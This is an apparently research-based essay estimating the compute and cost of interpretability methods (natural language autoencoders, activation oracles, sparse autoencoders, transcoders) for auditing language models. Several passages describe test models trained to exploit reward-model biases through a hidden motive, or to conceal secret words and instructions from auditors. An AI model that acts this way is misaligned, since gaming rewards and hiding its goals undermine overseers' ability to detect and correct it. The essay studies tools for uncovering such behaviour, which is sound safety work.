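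It is also unclear how useful a higher FVE is. During reinforcement learning, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test. Its scores on the other evaluations also rose, some modestly, while its writing quality steadily declined. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Claude Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the target models make this comparison hard to interpret. Even so, a team that trains an NLA for a particular purpose should probably test it on that purpose during the run, rather than simply pay for the highest FVE it can afford.

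In another experiment, the researchers trained an NLA on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in a reward model (a model that scores responses during training). They counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned this hidden motive. The count generally rose over training, with an unexplained spike about halfway through. Stopping there might have saved half the compute and given an auditor more descriptions that mention the motive, although the spike may be noise in the count, which was based on matching words.

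Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for the Claude models Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but their paper doesn't disclose the compute used. They mention only that they chose each budget pragmatically and that the runs differed in both the number of steps and the compute per step. The Gemma figure doesn't help much in estimating the compute, since Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. The researchers warn that the whole procedure may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, though Anthropic has evidently been able to afford it for at least one layer of a frontier model.

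### The price of covering every layer

Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. If each needed its own run, reinforcement learning would take $62 \times 576 = 35{,}712$ H100-hours, or about \$107,000 at \$3 an hour. This would take 93 days on the same sixteen chips. The AR would be smaller for early layers and larger for late ones, averaging half the size of the target instead of two-thirds, which would reduce the total by about 7 per cent. Scaling the Gemma figure by model size gives about 1,500 H100-hours per layer for Llama-3.3-70B, or 120,000 for all 80 layers.

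Nobody needs to spend as much as these totals to get useful descriptions. The totals are extrapolated from one run by assuming that every layer takes equally long to train and that training on one layer doesn't help with the next. An AV trained on layer 41 would probably be a good starting point for layer 42.

A more realistic expense is training an NLA at the wrong layer. For the Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one NLA just before the middle of the network, and its descriptions mentioned the reward model's biases as such. NLAs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual habits that the model had learned but never the motive behind them. *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* points out that this makes the choice of layer both important and expensive. The researchers knew from earlier work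 that the relevant feature was near the middle of the network, but most auditors would lack such knowledge. They might want NLAs at three or four depths, which for Gemma would take 1,700 to 2,300 H100-hours.

### Independent runs and replications

The four NLAs that accompany the paper each cover one layer: layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 32 of Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. Anyone who needs only these layers can download the NLAs and pay nothing for training. For reinforcement learning on the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took half of the activations from chats, whereas about 95 per cent of the Claude data resembled ordinary pretraining text. On the prompts in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, FVE was higher for the larger target models.

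Chalnev's Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles is a smaller, independent project, reported as an informal interim result. It consists of two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, one that turns middle-layer activations into text and one that turns the text back into activations. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, which were questions about a model's behaviour and predictions of nearby tokens. Reinforcement learning then ran for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 32, four descriptions per activation and at most 128 tokens per description. If the batch size counts activations, that is up to 66 million description tokens, less than half as many as in Bazzani and Mossing's main run. Chalnev does not report the hardware or training time.

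The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original activations (1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction). This can't be compared directly with an FVE of 0.71. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos\theta)$$

so a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.4. FVE divides that error by the average squared distance from the mean activation. If this average is 1, the FVE is 0.6. If it is 0.5, because all activations at the layer have a lot in common, the FVE is only 0.2.

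The descriptions from Chalnev's system usually had the right topic and structure but the wrong details. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The system also did no better than chance at revealing the language of a text, so Chalnev trained a second version on multilingual data, and it did much better. A gap in the training data for this kind of explainer may mean paying for another training run.

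A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, also informal, avoided paying for warm-start descriptions by having the released AV for the same model write them. It used layer 20 activations from ten random positions in each of 100,000 web documents, about a million in total. Reinforcement learning used four descriptions per activation and updated the AR only once every ten steps. The AV learned to exploit the errors of a frozen AR, and the reward became noise when the AR trained continuously. The replication shows that one person can get the procedure to work on a small model, but it is weaker as independent evidence that NLAs work because its AV learned its style of description from an existing NLA.

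ceselder's timing for a Qwen3.6-27B NLA provides a rough check on the Gemma figure. At that speed, 500 steps would take about 370 B200-hours. A B200 is roughly twice as fast as an H100, so this is in the same range as the 576 hours for Gemma. The Qwen run trained only LoRA adapters, so low-rank training evidently doesn't by itself keep the compute needed for an NLA low.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles cost far less to train. Karvonen and colleagues report training times for three open models, and these times are nearly proportional to the size of the target model.

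| Explainer | Layers used in training | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle for Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10 (H100) | 1.3 |
| Oracle for Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 12 (H100) | 1.3 |
| Oracle for Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 90 (H200) | 1.3 |
| NLA for Gemma-3-27B, without the warm start | 1 | 576 (H100) | 21 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so the rows are reasonably comparable. At 1.3 GPU-hours per billion parameters, an oracle for a 27-billion-parameter target would take about 35 GPU-hours, a sixteenth of the time needed for the Gemma NLA. At \$3 per GPU-hour, the oracle for Qwen3-8B costs \$30. The one for Llama-3.3-70B costs \$270, about as much as one hand-labelled probe in the earlier example.

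Of the million training examples, 600,000 are context-prediction tasks, 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from the classification datasets and 64,000 are questions about the target's instructions. The target and the oracle share weights, so the researchers switched the LoRA adapter off to produce each activation and on again to train the oracle. This avoided keeping a second copy of the model in memory and storing millions of activations. Grouping examples of similar length sped up training by 30 per cent without affecting the results. For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers stored each frozen weight in 8 bits instead of 16.

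More data helped, but the smaller dataset gave much of the benefit. On tests with models trained to hide a secret, an oracle trained only on the 64,000 questions about instructions performed within the margin of error of the best earlier methods that read a model's internals. However, it was sensitive to the learning rate. It correctly identified the gender that a target model assumed for its user in 91 per cent of cases at the best rate, but in only 65 per cent at the next best. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance can't tell which of these oracles to trust. Training on the larger dataset mostly removed this sensitivity.

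The reported hours leave out the search for good settings. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on Gemma-2-9B with the full dataset. If each run took 12 hours, the search used 72 GPU-hours, six times the figure in the table. They also spent \$1,000 on SAE explanations, then abandoned them because training on them gave mixed results. Such costs are normal in research, and the published figure for the Gemma NLA may leave out similar ones.

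An unpublished follow-up on Qwen3-8B reports that most of the improvement on its tests came within the first tenth of training, so a team could cut the cost of comparing training datasets by using runs of about an hour. It also warns that a falling training loss doesn't always mean a better oracle, especially when the task is predicting nearby tokens.

### One oracle for several layers

The extrapolation to 62 layers assumes a separate explainer for each layer, but one activation oracle can explain activations from several layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained each open-model oracle on activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model, in equal shares. On classification tasks, the oracles did about equally well at all three depths, and they remained strong at 33 and 66 per cent, which they were not trained on. They did much worse at the very start of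 the network and at 10 per cent depth, partly because those layers contain less of the relevant information.

Adding layers to an oracle's training data doesn't raise its cost as long as the total number of examples stays the same. However, the secrets that fine-tuned models had learned to hide were harder to recover from activations at 75 per cent depth than at 50 per cent, even though the oracles had trained on both. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers trained an oracle on a single middle layer and updated all of its weights instead of using LoRA. They don't report the hours for that run.

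NLAs may also work on layers other than their own, though the evidence is much weaker. The Qwen2.5-7B replication tested the layer-20 NLA, without retraining, on activations from all 28 layers across 2,000 texts. Between layers 10 and 25, FVE stayed above zero and cosine similarity above 0.5. In more than 40 per cent of cases, the right activation was among the ten, out of 500, closest to the reconstruction. Reconstructions from another text's description scored worse, so the descriptions contained something specific to each text. The method failed on the first few layers and on the last.

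The author concludes that a few NLAs spread across the network could cover most of it. The numbers don't fully support this. An FVE just above zero is only slightly better than always guessing the mean. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations because each layer adds to the same running total. A description made for layer 20 can therefore fit layer 17 fairly well without mentioning anything that distinguishes the two. An auditor who wants to know what a model computes between those layers would still need a better method.

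### Predictive Concept Decoders

Training a Predictive Concept Decoder probably costs roughly as much as training an oracle. Huang and colleagues trained theirs in runs of 72 million tokens or more. Each 48-token passage takes about $192N$ operations, where $N$ is 8 billion. The target uses $64N$ of these, and the decoder with its LoRA adapter uses $128N$.

If the 72 million tokens include every token in each stretch, the run takes $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about six hours on one H100 at a tenth of its rated speed. If they include only the 16 tokens of each stretch that the encoder compresses, the run takes about 19 hours. Both times are estimates from operation counts, not reported times, and exclude the later training on questions about users.

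The layer coverage is probably closer to an SAE's than to an oracle's. The encoder's 32,768 directions are meaningful only for the kind of activation they were learned from, and a different layer may represent the same concept in a different direction. Covering a second layer would therefore probably require another encoder and another round of joint training. At these prices, the extra training matters less than it does for an NLA.

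### Reusing an explainer on fine-tuned versions

Reuse across versions of a target is the best-supported way to save money. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the four released NLAs on 20 fine-tuned copies of each target, every copy trained to hide a secret word. The comparison used ten neutral prompts and ten that tried to make the model reveal its word. To measure how much fine-tuning had changed the activations, the study divided the average squared difference between the two models' activations by the usual variance among the original model's activations:

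$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{fine-tuned}},\, h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts usually differ from one another.

| Target | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
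| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The old NLA is clearly good enough for three of the targets. For Llama-3.3-70B, its FVE drops most on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour, which are the ones an auditor would want to examine. Llama started from a higher FVE, so even its worst results are comparable to those for the original Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor might still find the descriptions useful, but retraining could be worth the money for a model of that size.

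Measuring the shift takes only two passes through a model, so it is easy to check before reuse. But it doesn't reliably predict how much FVE will be lost. Gemma-3-27B lost very little FVE at a shift of 0.516, and for a given shift Llama's NLA lost nearly three times as much as any of the others.

An NLA cannot always be reused on a related model. The original NLA was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. The NLA's performance did not change significantly on a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a lightly adjusted conversational tone. Most updates that a laboratory makes to its models fall between these two cases, which leaves a large gap in the evidence.

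Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic usually start their Claude NLAs from an early stage of a model's post-training. They say the results appear to transfer to the pretrained model and to other versions that branch off from it, though they didn't study this carefully. If the results do transfer, a laboratory could train one NLA per generation of models instead of one per checkpoint, which would save most of its NLA training costs if it evaluates dozens of checkpoints.

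Oracles also transfer from a model to its fine-tuned versions. Karvonen and colleagues trained every oracle on the original model only, then applied it without further training to versions fine-tuned to have hidden words, instructions or harmful habits. These fine-tunes were narrow, however, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that realistic post-training changes a model in more ways at once.

### Describing the difference between two models

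An auditor who reuses an explainer often wants to know what fine-tuning changed. One approach is to run the same prompt through both models, subtract one activation from the other and have the AV describe the result:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The AV never saw such a vector in training, so it isn't obvious that this should work. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* first tested simple arithmetic on the activations of single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the best token position, the descriptions named the expected answer 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. For the secret-word models, descriptions of the difference named the hidden word for most of the 20 copies of each target, even though the prompts were unrelated to that word.

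Auditing a fine-tuned model with an explainer can take very little compute. The most informative positions in the study were those before the user's message, in the chat template and the system prompt. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the activations at these positions are the same for every prompt and the auditor needs to describe them only once. The prompts had at most 19 template, system and user positions in total, so describing every position four times would take at most 76 descriptions, and the fine-tuned model wouldn't have to generate any text.

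Some words, especially "book" and "song", turned up in descriptions of nearly every model, so a single mention proves little unless the auditor compares it with other fine-tunes. The test models also had one narrow habit each, and an auditor facing an unknown change wouldn't know which words in the descriptions to take seriously.

Larger NLAs weren't consistently better at this. Judged by the best position for each target, Qwen2.5-7B beat Gemma-3-12B, and Gemma-3-27B beat Llama-3.3-70B. Further training on differences helped, at least for the smallest model. The researchers continued reinforcement learning with a bonus for descriptions that named the right word. They trained on six secret words and used seven others for the final test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the model's own secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent on the unseen words, while mentions of other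 models' words mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. They didn't train the two larger NLAs this way because of the compute required.

### Cheaper designs

LoRA is the most common way to reduce training costs. All of the open-model oracles use it, and so do Chalnev's system and the Qwen3.6-27B NLA. It certainly saves memory, but its effect on quality is unclear because none of these projects trained the same explainer with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The Claude oracle used full fine-tuning, but it also differed from the open-model oracles in its data, prompt and method of inserting activations, so comparing them doesn't isolate LoRA's effect.

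Another idea is to pay for an NLA once and then turn it into an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 AV to answer questions, and all of them beat an oracle that started from the unmodified model. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce a better oracle, and the checkpoint with only the warm start sometimes did best. Preparing the model by training it to reproduce the text before an activation often worked just as well and took less compute. The researchers concluded that starting from an NLA isn't currently the most practical way to build an oracle, which seems right given the price difference.

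Giving an explainer several layers at once has improved its answers but slowed its training, because the extra activations make the prompts longer. In the follow-up on Qwen3-8B, the best single layer for the oracle was about 62 per cent of the way through the network, but five neighbouring layers together worked better. The follow-up also reports that choosing a single layer at about 65 per cent depth brings most of the gain with no extra compute. These results are informal too, and like Bazzani and Mossing's 28-layer NLA, they don't show that one explainer can fully describe every layer it reads.

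Shorter descriptions save compute in both training and use. The released NLAs are prompted to write two or three passages, and the Claude NLAs four or five. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the Claude NLAs' finished descriptions condensed to two or three sentences, the AR's reconstructions became substantially worse. This test probably overstates the loss from shorter descriptions, because neither the AV nor the AR had trained on such short texts, and an AV trained under a tight limit can learn what to leave out. It would be easy to measure the loss in FVE by training two NLAs that differ only in their token limit.

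There is less evidence for explainers smaller than their target. The AR is already smaller, since it needs only the layers up to the one it reconstructs. A smaller AV or oracle would use less compute per description, which would help anyone who wants to read many activations. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which explainers described activations from a different model, so the explainer and target don't have to be copies of the same model. But they also cite a finding by Li and colleagues that models explain their own computations better than other models do, and Karvonen and colleagues' own experiments use only matched pairs. A smaller explainer might also lack the knowledge to recognise some of what the larger model represents, and would then leave it out of its descriptions.

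## Reported costs of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes little compute per activation. The total compute depends on the number of features in each dictionary, the number of training activations and the number of layers that need an SAE. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind trained SAEs at a large enough scale to show how much compute an attempt at full coverage of a model takes.

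### Very large dictionaries for a single layer

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used 40 billion tokens to train an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. They had to split the dictionary 512 ways across their chips. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's activations, so outsiders can only guess at the compute. If the activations were as wide as Gemma-3-27B's, the SAE would have about 172 billion weights, and straightforward training would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The team's software skips most multiplications by zero, which in theory saves up to five-sixths of the work. Even with the full saving, training would take about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, more than thirty times the earlier estimate for an NLA on one layer of Gemma.

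The cost also rises faster than the size of the dictionary. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Each token takes compute in proportion to $n$, so training to that point costs

$$C \propto n \cdot n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

Doubling the number of features roughly triples the training compute, and ten times as many features take 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break eventually, because otherwise each feature would have almost no examples to learn from. They didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving. Larger target models also require more compute, because their activations are wider and the SAE needs more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

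Gao and colleagues wanted large dictionaries because they expected a model like GPT-4 to represent very many concepts. Even with a dictionary of 16 million features, many of the features they found in GPT-4 responded to more than one thing. They hoped better methods and more scale would fix this.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for the number of features and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Anthropic describes first tuning the method on small, affordable runs. A larger SAE can have more specific features. For example, one feature in the smallest SAE responds to famous tourist attractions, while one in the largest responds specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge.

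However, about 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's features were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the smallest SAE's features were dead, so a dictionary 32 times as large produced only about 11 times as many live features. Gao and colleagues kept the share of dead features in their SAE down to 7 per cent by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that revives dead features. That term added about 10 per cent to the compute, which is worthwhile if the alternative is losing most of the dictionary.

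### Every layer of a smaller model

Neither project covered more than one layer of its main target, but for *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with separate dictionaries for the attention step, the feed-forward step and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. There are more than 2,000 SAEs if you count the versions with different numbers of active features.

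Training one of these SAEs is fairly cheap. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, training on a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design. At that speed, the usual 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. Eight TPUv3s have about the same rated speed as one H100, so the run would take roughly 24 H100-hours, or \$72 at \$3 an hour.

The whole Gemma Scope suite used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so a fifth is about $6 \times 10^{22}$. At half its rated speed, about what the example above achieved, an H100 would need 35,000 hours for that many operations. This is almost exactly the earlier extrapolation for NLAs on all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The two projects differ greatly in what they produce, since Gemma Scope covers smaller models at three places in every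 layer and offers several versions of each dictionary. But SAEs evidently no longer save much compute once a team wants a comprehensive set of them.

Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is about 1.13 million gigabytes). For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one place in one layer took about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as rerunning the target once to regenerate them, and they needed the same activations for several SAEs.

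Google DeepMind trained a less complete set of SAEs for the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, covering only the residual stream at three of its 46 layers. Lieberum and colleagues say that the cost of comprehensive suites limits SAE research outside industry, and they released theirs so that others wouldn't have to repeat the training.

### Gemma Scope 2 and cross-layer transcoders

Google's second suite, Gemma Scope 2, extends this to newer and larger models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a set of SAEs and transcoders for the full Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested several of its transcoders. The transcoder tested two-thirds of the way through Gemma-3-27B has 262,144 features, about three-quarters of which were active at least once in the paper's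 data. An auditor of a Gemma model can therefore download an SAE or transcoder and pay only to run it, as with the released NLAs.

Cross-layer transcoders, the type behind the Dallas experiment, are harder to scale. Each feature helps predict the output of its own layer's feed-forward step and those of all later layers, and it needs a separate decoder vector for each one. For a target with $L$ layers, activations of width $d$ and $M$ features per layer, the number of weights is

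$$dM\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

Separate transcoders for every layer would need $2dML$ parameters. The cross-layer design is therefore $(L+3)/4$ times as large, which is about 7 times for Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 16 times for Gemma-3-27B (62 layers).

One of the two open cross-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined has 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. By this formula it has 14 billion weights, more than five times as many as the model it explains. A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-3-27B with a dictionary as wide as Gemma Scope 2's would have 2.8 trillion weights. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take 45 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 570 H100s. Computation grows more slowly than memory, because only the few features active for each token need decoding. But the memory requirement probably explains why the open cross-layer transcoders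 have narrow dictionaries and were trained on small models.

It isn't clear that the extra connections are worth the expense. In a preliminary check of the two open versions, the features that relied most on cross-layer decoders tended to be the least similar to the target model's components. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not match the original model's computation. Two narrow transcoders are too few to reject the design, but the result is a reason to test a small cross-layer transcoder before paying for a large one.

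### Error expressed as lost training compute

To see how much an SAE's reconstruction error matters, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and let the target finish its forward pass. They then measure how much worse it has become at predicting the next token. A common score, called loss recovered, compares this with the effect of setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

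Gao and colleagues report that the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2 per cent, but that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures can be right because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model. The denominator is then so large that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The conversion to compute uses the fact that a language model's loss falls ever more slowly towards a floor $E$ as its training compute $C$ grows:

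$$L(C) = E + AC^{-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{C_{\text{model}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{model}} - E}{L_{\text{SAE}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose a model's loss is 2.00, rises to 2.12 with the SAE inserted, and would be 13 with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is 98.9 per cent. But with a floor of 1.70 and $\alpha = 0.15$, a loss of 2.12 corresponds to only 11 per cent of the original compute, because the last small improvements in loss take the most compute and inserting the SAE removes them.

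In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues for reporting SAE error this way. He guesses that most SAEs keep 1 to 10 per cent of the target's effective compute, or less, and says the GPT-4 result was the best he knew of. Tracing a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs at once, which could increase the loss further.

One reply to Bushnaq is that the right scaling curve is hard to find, which is a serious practical problem because the result is very sensitive to the curve. If the floor in the example were 1.50 instead of 1.70, the same SAE would keep 24 per cent of the compute instead of 11 per cent. Another objection is that an SAE can be useful despite a large loss, since an auditor looking for deception doesn't need the features that help predict the next word of a recipe. Lost compute is best read as a rough indication of how much a dictionary leaves out.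 It also depends on where in the model the dictionary is applied. Lieberum and colleagues found that errors in the residual stream hurt predictions more than errors in the output of a single attention or feed-forward step, because all the information that later layers receive passes through the stream.

More training compute may not remove the error. Gao and colleagues' scaling curves fitted much better with a constant error term that more compute would not remove, possibly because activations contain some unstructured noise. Bushnaq suggests a different obstacle, using the example of a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit reads the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while another reads the "size" direction whatever the animal is. An activation can be written as a sum of animal directions or of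 attribute directions, but adding both sums would count everything twice. A dictionary of attributes therefore turns the elephant circuit into a tangle of small connections, and a dictionary of animals does the same to the size circuit.

A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units in this example and "elephant" is only a name for a bundle of them. Bushnaq replied that the model still has circuits that read the bundle, and that nobody would recognise those circuits in a diagram made of attributes. This reply seems right for the imagined model. How often real models work like this is an open question, but a wider dictionary won't help when they do.

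### Transcoder training in 2026

Shabalin and Piotrowski give the most useful recent figures for a small team. Most of their single-layer transcoders took about three hours each to train on one H200. They also trained five sets of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, each covering all 34 layers, in about 140 H200-hours, or 28 per set. That is less than an hour per layer, perhaps because one pass through the model can supply activations for every layer.

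A standard training run was short, using about 490 million tokens, a sixteenth of what most Gemma Scope SAEs received. As with the oracles, the finished run used only a small part of the total compute. The experiments behind the published results took 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours in total, not counting exploratory runs. Collecting activations for one set of probing tests took about 75 hours, as long as training 25 transcoders.

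The transcoder's three hours are not directly comparable to the 576 H100-hours for the Gemma-3-27B NLA. The chips are similar in speed, but the NLA's target model is almost seven times larger. A transcoder also models only what one feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream, and its features still have to be labeled.

The difference in model size is the easiest to adjust for. Scaling the 28 hours by the number of layers and the width of the activations gives about 110 H200-hours for a set of transcoders covering all of Gemma-3-27B. Scaling by the number of parameters gives about 190. With as many tokens as Gemma Scope used, the range would be about 1,700 to 3,100. Even the highest of these rough estimates is less than a tenth of the 35,712 hours for NLAs on every layer, and training on fewer tokens would take less time than the NLA for layer 41 alone. Gemma Scope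 used so much more compute because it trained many versions at three places per layer.

### Naming the features

After a language model describes a feature, researchers usually score the description, for example by testing whether a model can use it to pick out other passages that activate the feature. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost \$1,300 with Llama 3.1 or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about \$200,000 using earlier methods.

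Nearly all of the saving comes from scoring. Writing a million explanations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about \$3,400. Simulation, the older scoring method, cost \$96,000 per million features and has a model predict how active the feature is on every token. EleutherAI's cheaper methods cost about \$2,540 and have a model judge only whether a feature is active in a passage, or whether the highlighted words are the right ones.

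The table applies those 2024 prices to the dictionaries discussed above. The first two columns use a cheap scoring method.

| Features to name and score | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 262,144 features | \$75 | \$1,560 | \$26,000 |
| 62 layers of that width | \$4,600 | \$97,000 | \$1.6 million |
| Gemma Scope, 30 million features | \$8,600 | \$178,000 | \$3 million |

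Naming the features can therefore cost far more than training the dictionary. A three-hour transcoder run costs \$9 at \$3 per chip-hour, less than the cheapest labels for a dictionary of that size. These dollar amounts are only a guide, because prices have changed since 2024 and GPT-2's features may be easier to explain than those of a large model. An auditor investigating a single case can avoid most of the expense by naming only the features active in the relevant transcripts, but searching a whole dictionary for signs of deception requires naming every feature.

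The cheaper scores are also weaker checks. Their average had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation scores, which EleutherAI doesn't regard as the truth either. When it had a model write new passages from the explanations, many of them failed to activate the feature. Some features can't be named from their passages alone. One that EleutherAI examined was active on many function words and punctuation marks, and made sense only when the explaining model was also shown that the feature made words like "her" and "she" more likely to come next. Including this evidence for every feature would make the prompts longer and the names more expensive.

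### Reading neurons without a dictionary

The target model already computes intermediate values, called neurons, in each feed-forward layer. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 per layer. Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. If that problem is smaller than they thought, an auditor could read the neurons directly and avoid the cost of training a dictionary.

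Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the models the transcoders explain. They called a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. The table gives the results for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders two-thirds of the way through each target model.

| Target | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of all feature activity |
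|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

In the later layers of these models, most transcoder features copy something the target model already computes. The early layers have far fewer of these neuron features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and counted the features that appeared in both. They found about 9,800 at a width of 32,000 and 22,000 at a width of one million, so a dictionary about thirty times as large had little more than twice as many repeatable features. The larger count is close to the layer's total of 20,480 neurons when each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately. Most of the repeatable features were neuron features at nearly every width.

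A feature that appears in only one run may still be meaningful, since two dictionaries can divide the same structure differently. But other tests also favoured the neurons. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a small trained linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. The neurons did badly without this map, which for Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,144 features.

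Dictionaries still reconstruct the output of the feed-forward step more accurately and are much better at isolating rare, specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The passage that most strongly activated each chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. In another test, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". No single neuron in the layer they examined represented the colour. One responded to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder combined them into features that responded most strongly to "red" alone.

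Cammarata makes a much stronger claim about neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He helped find some of that evidence in InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. He now attributes this to the model's architecture. He reports that with ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

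Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B count each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90 per cent of these sides have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures of functions arise as a neuron's function gradually extends to neighbouring cases. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

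These numbers are far better than the 1.7 per cent of neurons that an OpenAI project rated as interpretable in 2023, but they come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how far into the weaker activations an auditor looks and on what counts as one job. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results only partly support him. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but harder when the sample included weaker ones. The "red" and "transparent" neuron is also an awkward case for his hypothesis. A defender could say that describing how things look is one job, but a standard that loose would make most neurons seem to have only one.

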